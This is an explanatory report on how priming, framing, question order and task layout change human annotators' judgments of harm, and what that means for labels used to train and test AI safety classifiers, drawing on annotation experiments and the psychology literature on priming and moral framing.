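# How priming and framing change human judgments of harm used to train and test AI models

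## How people's harm judgments become training and test data

Companies and researchers who build AI models pay people, called annotators or raters, to judge whether social-media posts, users' requests and chatbots' replies are offensive, harmful or safe. Developers use some of these answers to train content filters what to block and chatbots what to avoid. Researchers treat others as the correct answers when they test a model's safety. In both cases, the answer is taken as a fact about the text, though it also depends on the question. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) connects this problem to survey research, where decades of experiments found that the wording and order of questions change people's answers, and change opinions more than reports of fact.

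In a made-up example, a user tells a chatbot that a flatmate keeps stealing food and asks how to teach the thief a lesson. The chatbot suggests lacing a sandwich with extremely hot chilli sauce. The case is mild enough that people would disagree about whether the reply is harmful.

### From the screen to the label

Projects differ a good deal in what they show annotators. *DICES Dataset* (2023) includes a set of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, who saw the preceding turns but judged only the chatbot's last response. Annotators for *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) also read the request and reply together, but were told to score only the reply, ignore its polish and ask whether it would materially help someone do harm. The chilli reply may pass that test, since it adds little to what any prankster knows. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual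 safety benchmark, showed annotators each item next to a risk category and a written rule, and had them decide whether the item broke the rule. The same sandwich example could easily fail if it were shown under a category such as "physical injury".

The *annotation instrument* is everything an annotator sees besides the item: the question, answer options, definitions, examples, warnings, screen layout and order. Kern and colleagues introduced the term *annotation sensitivity* for how much labels, and the models trained on them, change with the instrument.

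Dataset builders next combine several answers into one label. Suppose ten annotators rate the chilli reply and six call it unsafe. A majority vote labels it unsafe and discards the four dissenting answers. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a set of safety classifiers for Polish, instead trained them on the share of votes, here 0.6, and used a 60% threshold only where a test needed a yes or no. If one of the six annotators had called the reply safe, it would fall below that threshold and count as safe, while *BabelSafe* would count the five–five split as a tie. When a vote is this close, a priming or framing effect that changes one answer in ten is enough to change the outcome.

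Models often help label the data as well. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training filters that screen chatbot traffic, at least three annotators judged each conversation as a whole, and the majority vote set its label. If the conversation was labeled "safe", the reply was also labeled safe. If it was labeled "unsafe", a jury of language models judged the reply separately, because the annotators might have objected only to the request. *AICompanionBench* (2026) relied on a single human annotator, whose first labels agreed only moderately with the models' predictions. The annotator then reviewed the labels alongside those predictions, and the revised labels became the benchmark's ground truth. Kern and colleagues had warned that people doing this kind of review may rely on the suggested answer instead of making their own judgment.

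The finished label can help train a classifier. It can also help train a reward model, which learns to predict the responses people prefer and is then used to train a chatbot. The label can also serve as a reference answer in a test. If the chilli reply is labelled unsafe, a filter that lets it through loses a point.

Majority voting reduces some of the variation between individual annotators. In *BabelSafe*, where a language model produced the labels and people checked them, single annotators matched the label for a response 72.6% of the time on average, and the majority of ten matched it for 82.7% of responses. But all ten read the same category and the same rule, so if these biased everyone in the same direction, voting would not remove the bias.

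### Priming, framing, order and demand

*Priming* is a change in judgment caused by an earlier experience that brings certain ideas to mind. For example, an annotator who has just read a news story about a poisoned lunch may find the chilli sandwich more sinister. Psychologists use the word only for an influence that works unnoticed. *Politicians lie, so do I* reproduces Bargh and Chartrand's definition of priming as a passive, subtle and unobtrusive activation of ideas. *Smelly primes* explains that, for social psychologists, a person may notice the prime itself and still be unaware of its effect.

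Annotation papers use the word "priming" more loosely than psychologists do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave some annotators a written note with a tweet's likely dialect, and explained that certain words are usually less toxic when minority speakers use them. They called this "dialect priming", and called a similar note about the author's likely race "race priming". A psychologist would call both notes information or instruction, since annotators read them, understand their purpose and can apply them deliberately. Later papers kept the looser usage. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, calls the technique "annotator priming", and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) says that its own instructions left out "race and dialect priming". Doubts about whether unnoticed cues change behaviour are therefore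 no reason to doubt that an explicit note changes labels.

A *framing effect* is a change in judgment when the same matter is described or asked about in different words. Annotators asked "Is this reply harmful?" may look for different things in the chilli suggestion than those asked "Is this reply acceptable?", and the share who object may differ. Notaro, Mariel and Hadjichristidis (2024), in *On the psychology of environmental preferences*, also count the order of the options as framing, but this report uses a separate term, *order effect*, for a change in judgment caused by the sequence of questions or items. For example, the sandwich reply looks trivial after twenty replies about explosives but may stand out after twenty recipes.

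A *demand effect* is a change in answers because participants infer what the researcher wants. If the task is titled "Help us catch dangerous AI answers", an annotator may flag the chilli reply to be helpful. The idea goes back to the psychologist Martin Orne. According to *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, participants in the original accounts responded to what they took to be researchers' implicit preferences, rather than to explicit instructions. An annotator who follows a written rule is therefore not showing a demand effect. Real annotation tasks do contain hints about what researchers want. For example, the instructions that Sap and colleagues reproduce warn workers that answers "very different from what we're looking for" might limit their future tasks.

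It is uncertain whether such cues change people's answers. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what the researchers expected. This changed participants' beliefs about the hypothesis but did not detectably shift their answers toward it, even in a moral dilemma. A warning about future earnings could have a stronger effect than a sentence about a hypothesis.

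One change to an instrument can affect judgments in several of these ways at once. The note about race gives annotators information, may bring stereotypes to mind, and may signal that the researchers hope for lenient answers. Sap and colleagues mention that the wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced their annotators.

### What a label is made of

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement with error, as survey researchers treat an answer. On an underlying continuous scale, the response of annotator *i* to item *j* on occasion *t* is a sum:

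Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The first term, μ, is the item's true value. β is the item's difficulty, for instance whether the chatbot's suggestion reads as a joke. ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, such as strictness, and σ is situational noise from fatigue, distraction or mood. A crowd worker in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) gave an example of σ, saying that a borderline tweet might count as non-hate speech "depending on my mood that day". Another function converts the sum into the probability of a given label.

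Chew and colleagues tried the model on 500 sentence pairs that four annotators had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Errors varied with the item, the annotator and the occasion. Whether items or annotators varied more depended on how an error was defined. When errors were measured against the consensus label, items varied more than annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When they were measured against each annotator's own later judgment, nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.19, compared with 0.05 for items). Results from four people on one logical task are weak evidence about harm ratings, but they do show that the model's terms correspond to variation in real data.

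The equation has no term for the instrument, and Chew and colleagues leave task and order effects to future work. The two terms below are an addition to their model. They also require a different reading of the scale, which in the original runs towards the correct answer and here runs towards "harmful", so that a shift has a direction. For version *k* of an instrument:

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ + cₖ + sⱼₖ

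The *common shift*, c, is the average amount by which a version of the instrument changes judgments across all items. The *specific shift*, s, is the additional change, up or down, for one item. Both are measured relative to another version, since no instrument is neutral. *ConStance* (2017), a model of how annotators infer people's political stances, is a precedent. In this model, the context shown to annotators first changes the true label into a context-specific one, which the annotator then distorts.

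An invented example shows why the specific shift is harder to correct. Three replies each have a harm score from 0 to 100, and those above 50 get the label "harmful".

| Reply | Version A | Version B: common shift of +10 | Version C: specific shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilli sandwich | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Lock-picking tips | 55 | 65 | 45 |
| Insult | 70 | 80 | 70 |

Version B adds one harmful label. With a sample of items rated under both version B and the original, a researcher can estimate the ten-point shift, raise the cut-off to 60 and recover the old labels. Version C swaps the order of the sandwich and the lock-picking tips, and no cut-off can restore it. The totals don't reveal the swap, because the average shift is zero and two of the three replies are still labeled harmful. Hiring more annotators to use version C would only make the wrong order more certain. To correct it, the researcher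 would have to estimate the shift for each item, or at least for each kind of item.

Even if priming or framing shifts the judged harm of every item by the same amount, the labels of borderline items change most. On a log-odds scale, a shift of 0.5 raises the chance of a "harmful" label from 50% to 62% for one item, but only from 95% to 97% for another.

The same version can also affect annotators differently, which neither term captures. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) found such differences among seven language models labelling tweets. Presenting the tweets in batches of six raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for the other four.

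All this assumes that μ exists, and for some harm questions it may not. Chew and colleagues allow each annotator a personal truth, which is a shared value plus that person's stable departure from it. In one of their examples, one person always finds the sentence "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, and neither is making a mistake. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 harm ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts, chosen to include borderline cases where people meaningfully disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates such value pluralism from two other sources of disagreement: failures to carry out the task, as when an annotator rates the request instead of the reply, and gaps in the policy, such as how to rate a refusal that still shows the user where to look. Even a stable personal truth may not exist if, as *RLHF May Not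 Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests, some ratings are non-attitudes or preferences that people construct on the spot.

The effect of the annotation instrument can be measured even when there is no true label, because it is the difference between the labels collected with different versions. Kern and colleagues regard this effect as noise if one correct label exists. If the versions are equally valid, they call it concept drift caused by the researcher, because the model learns a slightly different idea of hate speech when someone rearranges the form.

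### Measuring a shift

*Prevalence* can mean the share of items that are harmful or the share that annotators label harmful, and the two can differ. The figures here are for labels. Kern and colleagues had annotators judge the same 3,000 tweets under five layouts with the same definitions. When annotators judged hate speech and offensive language on one screen, 26.8% of the annotations were "hate speech". When they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language, the figure was 33.5%, an increase of 6.7 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. Reiter and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of prevalence across all five layouts was 2.7 percentage points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language.

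Prevalence would miss what happened in version C, where labels changed places. For that one needs a measure of agreement item by item. Raw agreement misleads, because two annotators who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time without reading. *Kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Sap and colleagues report that pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone (kappa 0.48) and 74% of the time on whether it offended them personally (kappa 0.30). Calculating back from these figures, chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement on the first question and 63% on the second, where more of the answers were "no".

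The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be wider. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators judged replies to several families of jailbreak, prompts that try to trick a model into harmful output. They were unanimous on 92% of replies in one family, with a kappa of 0.527, and on 83% in another, with a kappa of 0.773. If all three rated every reply, those figures imply about 94% of the labels in the first family were in one category, while labels in the second were split almost evenly. Kappa therefore depends on how the labels are split between categories. A new rating instrument may change that split, so a change in kappa alone is hard to interpret.

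Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, and Fleiss' kappa handles several annotators. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure, but it is calculated from disagreement and can handle missing answers and ordered scales. Kern and colleagues used it to compare the most common label for each tweet between layouts, and found values of 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. The groups would have disagreed on some tweets even with identical layouts, because each label came from three people and a different group used each layout.

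Some researchers reject these agreement statistics for harm ratings. *Bielik Guard* omits them on the ground that they assume a single correct label. That objection applies when low agreement is read as a sign of poor work, but it is weaker when the aim is to compare instruments. In such comparisons, the more common error is to take high agreement as reassurance. Reiter and colleagues ran the same language model repeatedly on the same tweets and found a median kappa of 0.91 when the task design stayed the same, but only 0.76 when it changed.

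## What psychology has found about priming and framing

Psychologists' findings on framing have held up fairly well. The evidence on priming ranges from solid for effects on word recognition to very doubtful for the claim that a cue people don't notice can change what they do.

### From word recognition to walking speed

*Semantic priming* is the well-established finding. Participants see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. As Notaro and colleagues recount, people recognise "nurse" more quickly after "doctor" than after "airplane". The usual explanation, *spreading activation*, is that memory resembles a web of linked concepts, and activating one makes its neighbours easier to reach. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists a meta-analysis of semantic priming with primes shown too briefly to notice, which found a large average effect of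 d = 0.80. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Rating a reply as harmful is more like forming an impression of a person than like spotting a word. Priming seems to affect impressions too, though less strongly. People who have just read words such as "rude" and "stab" tend to see a stranger as more hostile. A 2004 meta-analysis estimated this effect at d = 0.35 and found that it reversed when people compared the stranger with an extreme example (d = −0.51) or corrected for an influence they suspected (d = −0.68). The meta-analysis included no check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, so all three effects may be smaller than reported.

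In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows made the bolder claim that incidental cues change behaviour. They had participants unscramble sentences, and gave some of them sentences containing words related to old age. Those participants then walked down the hallway more slowly than the others as they left, and almost none reported noticing any influence.

In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the study with 120 Belgian students, twice the original number. They timed the walk with hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and didn't tell the experimenters which students had received which sentences. Primed students took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, a difference too small to detect statistically.

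In a further experiment, Doyen and colleagues persuaded five experimenters that primed students would walk slowly and another five that they would walk fast. This time the experimenters knew who had been primed. The sensors registered slowing only among students whose experimenter expected it (6.95 seconds, against 6.52 for unprimed students). Experimenters who expected fast walking recorded it on their stopwatches, but the sensors showed no difference. The experiment had only 50 students, so it is weak evidence about how expectations reach participants. But experimenters' expectations could be another explanation for the 1996 result, because the original paper doesn't mention any step to keep the experimenter who handed out the sentences from knowing which version a student had.

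### What the meta-analyses can support

Defenders of behavioural priming now rely mostly on averages over many studies. Dai and colleagues pooled 351 studies, with primes ranging from words about achievement to pictures of banknotes, and found an average effect of d = 0.37. An earlier pool of 133 studies, summarised by Weingarten, Chen and colleagues in *On Priming Action*, had given almost the same figure. Dai and colleagues then ran several checks for publication bias, which gave very different answers:

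| Estimate | What it assumes or includes | d |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | All studies | 0.37 |
| Unpublished | Only unpublished reports | 0.26 |
| PEESE | Removes the part of the effect that grows with a study's sampling variance | 0.29 |
| PET | The same, using the standard error | 0.15 |
| Two-tailed selection | Results that are not significant in either direction mostly stay unpublished | 0.27 |
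| One-tailed selection | Results that are not significantly positive mostly stay unpublished | 0.03 |
| Preregistered | Only studies whose researchers registered their plans in advance | 0.02 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that priming is real. They prefer the two-tailed assumption because the effects in their data range from negative to positive. Another method for modelling selective publication left a significant effect even under severe one-tailed bias. But the one-tailed assumption is hard to rule out, because a researcher who predicts that words about old age slow people down has little reason to publish a null result, and perhaps not much more reason to publish the opposite result. The preregistered estimate rests on only 13 effect sizes, mostly from replications, and Dai and colleagues call it "not decisive, if informative at all".

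The effects also vary widely around the average. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) criticizes the meta-analysis for not giving a prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new study should fall. The published variances imply an interval from about −0.4 to 1.2, so a new priming study could easily find no effect, or one opposite to what was expected. The critique also points out that 84% of the effects came from primes people could see. Even if the average were right, it would be weak evidence about influences that people don't notice.

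Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications. Of the 18 whose teams included an author of the original study, 12 succeeded, and the average effect was d = 0.40. None of the 52 by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03. Original authors may know unpublished details of the procedure. They may also pass on their expectations to participants, as Doyen's experimenters seem to have done, or be more likely to publish a success. An annotation project is like an independent team, so the sensible default is to expect no effect from an unnoticed cue.

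### The disease problem, and forbidding versus not allowing

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981. Participants read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. In one version, Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D, but 72% of participants offered A chose it, compared with 22% of those offered C. People tended to avoid risk when they read about lives saved and to accept it when they read about deaths.

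Survey researchers had found a similar effect forty years earlier. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62% of one American sample said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a comparable sample said it should forbid them, although the result for the speaker is the same. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later traced the gap to people without a strong view, who tend to say no to whichever question they are asked. They don't want to forbid the speech, which sounds harsh, or to allow it, which sounds like approval. If the same holds for judgments of chatbot replies, more annotators would refuse to allow the chilli-sandwich reply than would vote to forbid it.

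### Wording and order in moral judgment

Most research on framing concerns choices, but harm ratings are closer to moral judgments. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect between groups was d = 0.50. But many results were only just statistically significant, and small studies with weak effects were missing. When McDonald and colleagues filled in the 93 results that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to 0.22.

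Suppose half of annotators would call the chilli reply harmful under one wording. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.22 under another wording would raise that share to about 59%, and a shift of 0.50 would raise it to about 69%. The estimate may not carry over to harm ratings, because about 85% of the effect sizes came from the disease problem or variants of it. The average for scenarios with no lives at stake was 0.43, not detectably different from the rest, but there were only 25 such effects.

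*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. The paper covers only moral evaluations, not questions about what people would choose. Most of its cases are order effects, which it counts as framing. In one, a man lies about a defect to sell a car, either to a stranger or to a friend. When participants read about the stranger first, 88% judged it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% when they read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point gap to mean that 22% of judgments depended on order and 78% did not. Across all the cases with a significant effect, an average of 80% of judgments stayed the same.

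McDonald and colleagues object that the difference between two groups given different versions doesn't measure how likely any one person's judgment is to flip, because shifts towards "wrong" in some people can cancel out shifts away from it in others. Demaree-Cotton's own table includes an experiment in which people decided whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the person was "you" and 53% when it was "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. An equal mix of philosophers and non-philosophers would show a difference of less than four points, although the figure rose by 34 points in one group and fell by 27 in the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups is not enough, and they gave the same people both versions.

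According to *Reliable but not home free?* (2016), framing can change how strongly people hold a judgment even when the judgment itself stays the same. A yes-or-no label wouldn't show such a change, but a severity rating from 0 to 100 might.

Order affects some moral judgments more than others. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes a pattern in which only judgments of normally acceptable acts shift, and only when an unacceptable act comes immediately before. The standard examples are trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one experiment in Demaree-Cotton's table, 32% of participants who started with the most acceptable case said it was wrong to divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, compared with 68% of those who started with the least acceptable case. For pushing a man in front of the trolley,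 which most people condemn, order made almost no difference (76% and 80%). The experiment was small, with 25 people per order, but other researchers have also found that order has little effect on judgments of the pushing case.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and in other people. The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with degrees in other fields. They asked half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce the effects of framing or order. The effects were also no smaller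 among people with expertise on these specific problems or people who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

### Why answers move

Two explanations from survey and decision research fit these results, and they have different consequences for labels. The first is that some people have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same questions at different times. On several political issues the answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI training and argues that people give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

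The other explanation is that people do have relevant values, but work out an answer only when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this "the construction of preference" in 1995. One sign of it is that people may choose option A over B, yet rate B higher when they score each on a numerical scale. In a similar account of political opinions, the political scientist John Zaller described people as holding many considerations, often conflicting ones, and answering from whichever come to mind. An annotator might think both that hot chilli can hurt someone and that the user is obviously joking. Asking about "physical injury" brings up the first thought, while asking about "tone" may bring up the second.

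Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences by repeating questions. A non-attitude changes even when the same question is asked again later, while a constructed preference changes with the wording. They allow that one answer can have features of both. The difference matters for a dataset because adding annotators helps with random answers but not with a shift that all annotators share.

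In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2025) argues that people can hold several firm intuitions that contradict each other, and he doubts that framing effects show unstable minds. In the disease problem, the safe option seems right when the text describes lives saved, the risky one seems right when it describes deaths, and it also seems obvious that the answer should be the same both times. Knobe reports having all three intuitions at once, much as a visual illusion persists after one learns that it is an illusion. This would help explain why philosophers who know the disease problem still fall for it. It also means that an annotator could answer one wording the same way for years and still answer another wording differently, so repeating a question in the same wording does not test for framing effects.

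### When a shift is reasonable

Calling a shift a bias assumes that the two versions mean the same thing, and some psychologists and philosophers deny that they do. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, Program A is better than Program C, so it makes sense to prefer it. Demaree-Cotton makes a similar point about "you" and "Jim". People know their own motives, their abilities and how an act would affect them, but know none of this about a stranger, so changing the name also changes the facts they can use to judge.

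McDonald and colleagues answer that critics would have to make this case separately for each experiment, and that it doesn't change the measured size of the shift. But it does change what the shift means. "Is this reply harmful?" and "Does this reply break our rule on physical injury?" are different questions, so an annotator who says no to the first and yes to the second may be right both times. People also infer from a question's wording what the person asking cares about, which is a normal part of conversation. If annotators see both versions side by side and stand by their different answers, the versions were probably different questions. The difference looks more like a bias if it embarrasses them.

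### What to expect from annotators

This evidence suggests that what annotators read and use, such as a definition of harm or a note about a speaker's dialect, should affect their judgments far more than cues they barely notice. The evidence for unnoticed cues is weak, so there is little reason to worry about the picture on a login page or the smell of the office. Between these are things that annotators notice but nobody meant as guidance, such as the previous item or a changing mix of harmful and harmless items. Order effects in moral judgment are reason enough to take these seriously. Priming of impressions is harder to place, because annotators who have just read twenty hostile messages are in much the same position as study participants who read hostile words. The effects on those participants ran in both directions, so even the direction of any shift in annotators' judgments is hard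 to predict.

Framing should affect judgments of ambiguous items most. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside morality in which framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes or when the thing they are judging is extreme. Participants in the trolley experiments likewise changed their minds about diverting the trolley, but not about pushing the man. So a new wording should change more votes on the chilli sandwich than on instructions for poisoning a reservoir. It is uncertain whether annotators' confidence protects them from framing, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find smaller effects among people who said their opinions were stable. A project looking for the labels most at risk would therefore do better to check where annotators disagree than to ask them how sure they are.

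## How the question is put

Kern and colleagues showed annotators the same 3,000 tweets in five layouts, and later research on annotation instruments builds on this experiment. The English tweets came from an older hate-speech dataset. The researchers recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and randomly assigned each to one layout. They collected three annotations per tweet in every layout, almost 45,000 in all.

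Every annotator first read the same tutorial. It defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group, or that is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. Offensive language was anything highly offensive to some people that fell short of hate speech. But the tutorial also included a tweet that counted as both, even though the second definition excludes hate speech. Annotators therefore had some room to decide whether a hateful tweet was also offensive.

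| Layout | What annotators did | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saw both labels and "neither" on one screen, and ticked all that applied | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | Judged each tweet for hate speech, then on the next screen for offensive language | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | The same, with offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | Judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
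| E | The same, with offensive language first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Each label's share varied by about seven percentage points. That may be more than a typical project would see, because Kern and colleagues deliberately included many tweets that people disagree about. The three annotators who labelled each tweet for the original dataset had disagreed on about 64% of the sample.

### Why the layouts produced different labels

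Layout A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, since it takes the fewest clicks. They suggest two explanations for the low counts, but their data can't separate them. One is *satisficing*, survey researchers' term for choosing a good-enough answer instead of considering every option. An annotator who ticks "hate speech", the first option in the list, may move on without ticking "offensive language" too. This could explain why offensive-language labels were seven points rarer than in layout B, but not why hate-speech labels were also rarer, by three points. The other explanation is *distinction bias*: seeing two categories side by side may lead people to exaggerate the difference between them. Kern and colleagues write that they should have added a sixth layout with the options reversed, to measure the effect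 of their position.

In layouts D and E, annotators assigned each label less often when it came on their second pass through the tweets, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue. In a later analysis reported in *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), annotators became slightly less likely to flag tweets as the task went on. But annotators on a second pass had also read every tweet before, so a crude joke may have shocked them less.

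Fatigue doesn't explain why layout D produced more hate-speech labels than layout B, since both asked about hate speech first. The experiment did not test why, but annotators may want to object to a nasty tweet and use whatever label is available. In layout B, they soon learn that a question about offensive language follows each tweet, so they can save the milder cases for it. In layout D, "hate speech" is the only label they can use to object for up to 50 tweets.

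The order of the two questions within a tweet mattered less. Asking about hate speech second lowered the share of hate speech labels by 1.4 percentage points, and the order barely changed the share for offensive language. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as highly significant (t = 5.93), but a simple calculation from the published percentages, treating every label as independent, gives a t of only about 2.1. Comparing the same tweets could raise that figure, but allowing for the many labels from each annotator would normally lower it. The larger gaps in the table are better evidence that layout matters.

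### Models trained on the five sets of labels

To see whether these differences carry over to models, Kern and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier on the labels from each layout. BERT is a language model with about 110 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They trained each classifier on 2,250 tweets and tested it on the remaining 750. They kept all three labels for each tweet instead of taking a majority vote, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

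They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a classifier's accuracy on positive and on negative labels, on which guessing scores 0.5. On test labels pooled from all five layouts, scores ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. Layout A produced the worst classifier for offensive language, and layout C the worst for hate speech. The differences were even smaller on ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a negative one. It ranged from 0.846 to 0.866 for offensive language and from 0.794 to 0.806 for hate speech. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff score above which a classifier answers "yes", so the five classifiers seem to have ranked tweets about equally well, and part of the difference in balanced accuracy probably came from their cutoffs.

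Classifiers with similar accuracy can still disagree about particular tweets. For offensive language, classifiers trained on layouts B to E agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90) but less with the classifier trained on layout A (0.68 to 0.75). So a developer who put both questions on one screen, as in layout A, would get a filter that flags somewhat different tweets. For hate speech, agreement between classifiers ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and no single layout stood out. These figures don't isolate the effect of layout, because Kern and colleagues don't report how much two classifiers trained on labels from the same layout disagree.

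Kern and colleagues found that classifiers had no advantage on test labels from the layout they were trained on. Such an advantage would have suggested that classifiers learned a different idea of hate speech from each layout. The layout used for the test labels often mattered more than the one used for training. For example, classifiers did worse on offensive-language labels from layout D, where annotators assigned them on the second pass, than on those from layout E, where annotators assigned them first. A developer who compares two filters using test sets from different layouts could therefore mistake an effect of the layout for a difference between the filters.

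The experiment shows that layout can change which posts a classifier flags and how well it seems to perform. It does not show that any layout makes a classifier worse at detecting harmful posts, because there was no independent standard of which posts are harmful. Kern and colleagues did not recommend any of the five layouts, and they left open whether layout would affect language models used as annotators. Reiter and colleagues later found that it does.

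### When an answer skips a question

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment by most of the same team, tested how the structure of a hate-speech task affects its labels and found larger shifts. According to the team's presentation of the results, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 annotators each labelled the same 20 tweets. In one version, annotators chose the best of three categories: hate speech, offensive language or neither. In a second, they first decided whether a tweet was hate speech and, only if they said no, whether it was offensive language. In a third, they first decided whether it was offensive language and, only if they said yes, whether it was hate speech.

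Kern and colleagues report the resulting percentages. The totals in the last column are sums, which is valid because each tweet could be in only one category.

| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, one choice | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

Work on a tweet ended after a "yes" if the hate speech question came first, or after a "no" if the offensive language question did. In both cases, the answer that avoided another question was more common. Survey researchers have found the same habit in interviews, where people learn which answers trigger more questions and start to avoid those answers, and they call it *motivated misreporting*. The low total in the last row could also arise without misreporting, because someone who found a politely worded tweet hateful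 but not "offensive" would answer "no" to the offensive language question and never be asked about hate speech.

In the later experiment, everyone had to answer both questions, so no answer saved work. Asking about hate speech second instead of first lowered its share by only 1.4 to 1.7 points, compared with a difference of 7.3 points in the earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiment used only 20 tweets and different categories, but it suggests that being able to skip a question matters more than the order itself. Annotators skip questions in real projects too. For *TIDE* (2023), a dataset and set of tools for detecting mentions of identity groups, annotators rated a comment's toxicity, and those who answered "not toxic" skipped a further question about attacks on identity. An annotator in a hurry would therefore have had a reason to choose "not toxic".

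### Asking about features or about a rule

All these versions asked whether a tweet was hateful or offensive. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared asking whether an item has certain features with asking whether it breaks a rule against them. An annotator might agree that the chilli-sandwich reply describes a way to cause pain, but deny that it breaks a rule against describing ways to cause pain.

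One of their four settings was an online forum whose rule banned comments that were negative about characteristics such as race or religion, threatened someone, or used obscene language. One group of annotators read the rule, said whether each comment broke it, and then marked which of the three features justified their verdict. Another group never saw the rule and only said whether each feature was present. The researchers then applied the rule to the second group's answers, counting a comment as a violation if the annotator had marked any feature. The other three settings used photographs, judged against an invented dress code, school-meal policy, or apartment-building rule about dogs. In each setting, 20 people per group judged each of 2,000 items.

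Asking about features produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same verdicts. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and below 8 for clothing and comments. Of the four settings, comments are the closest to harm ratings, so the smaller gap is the better guide for those ratings.

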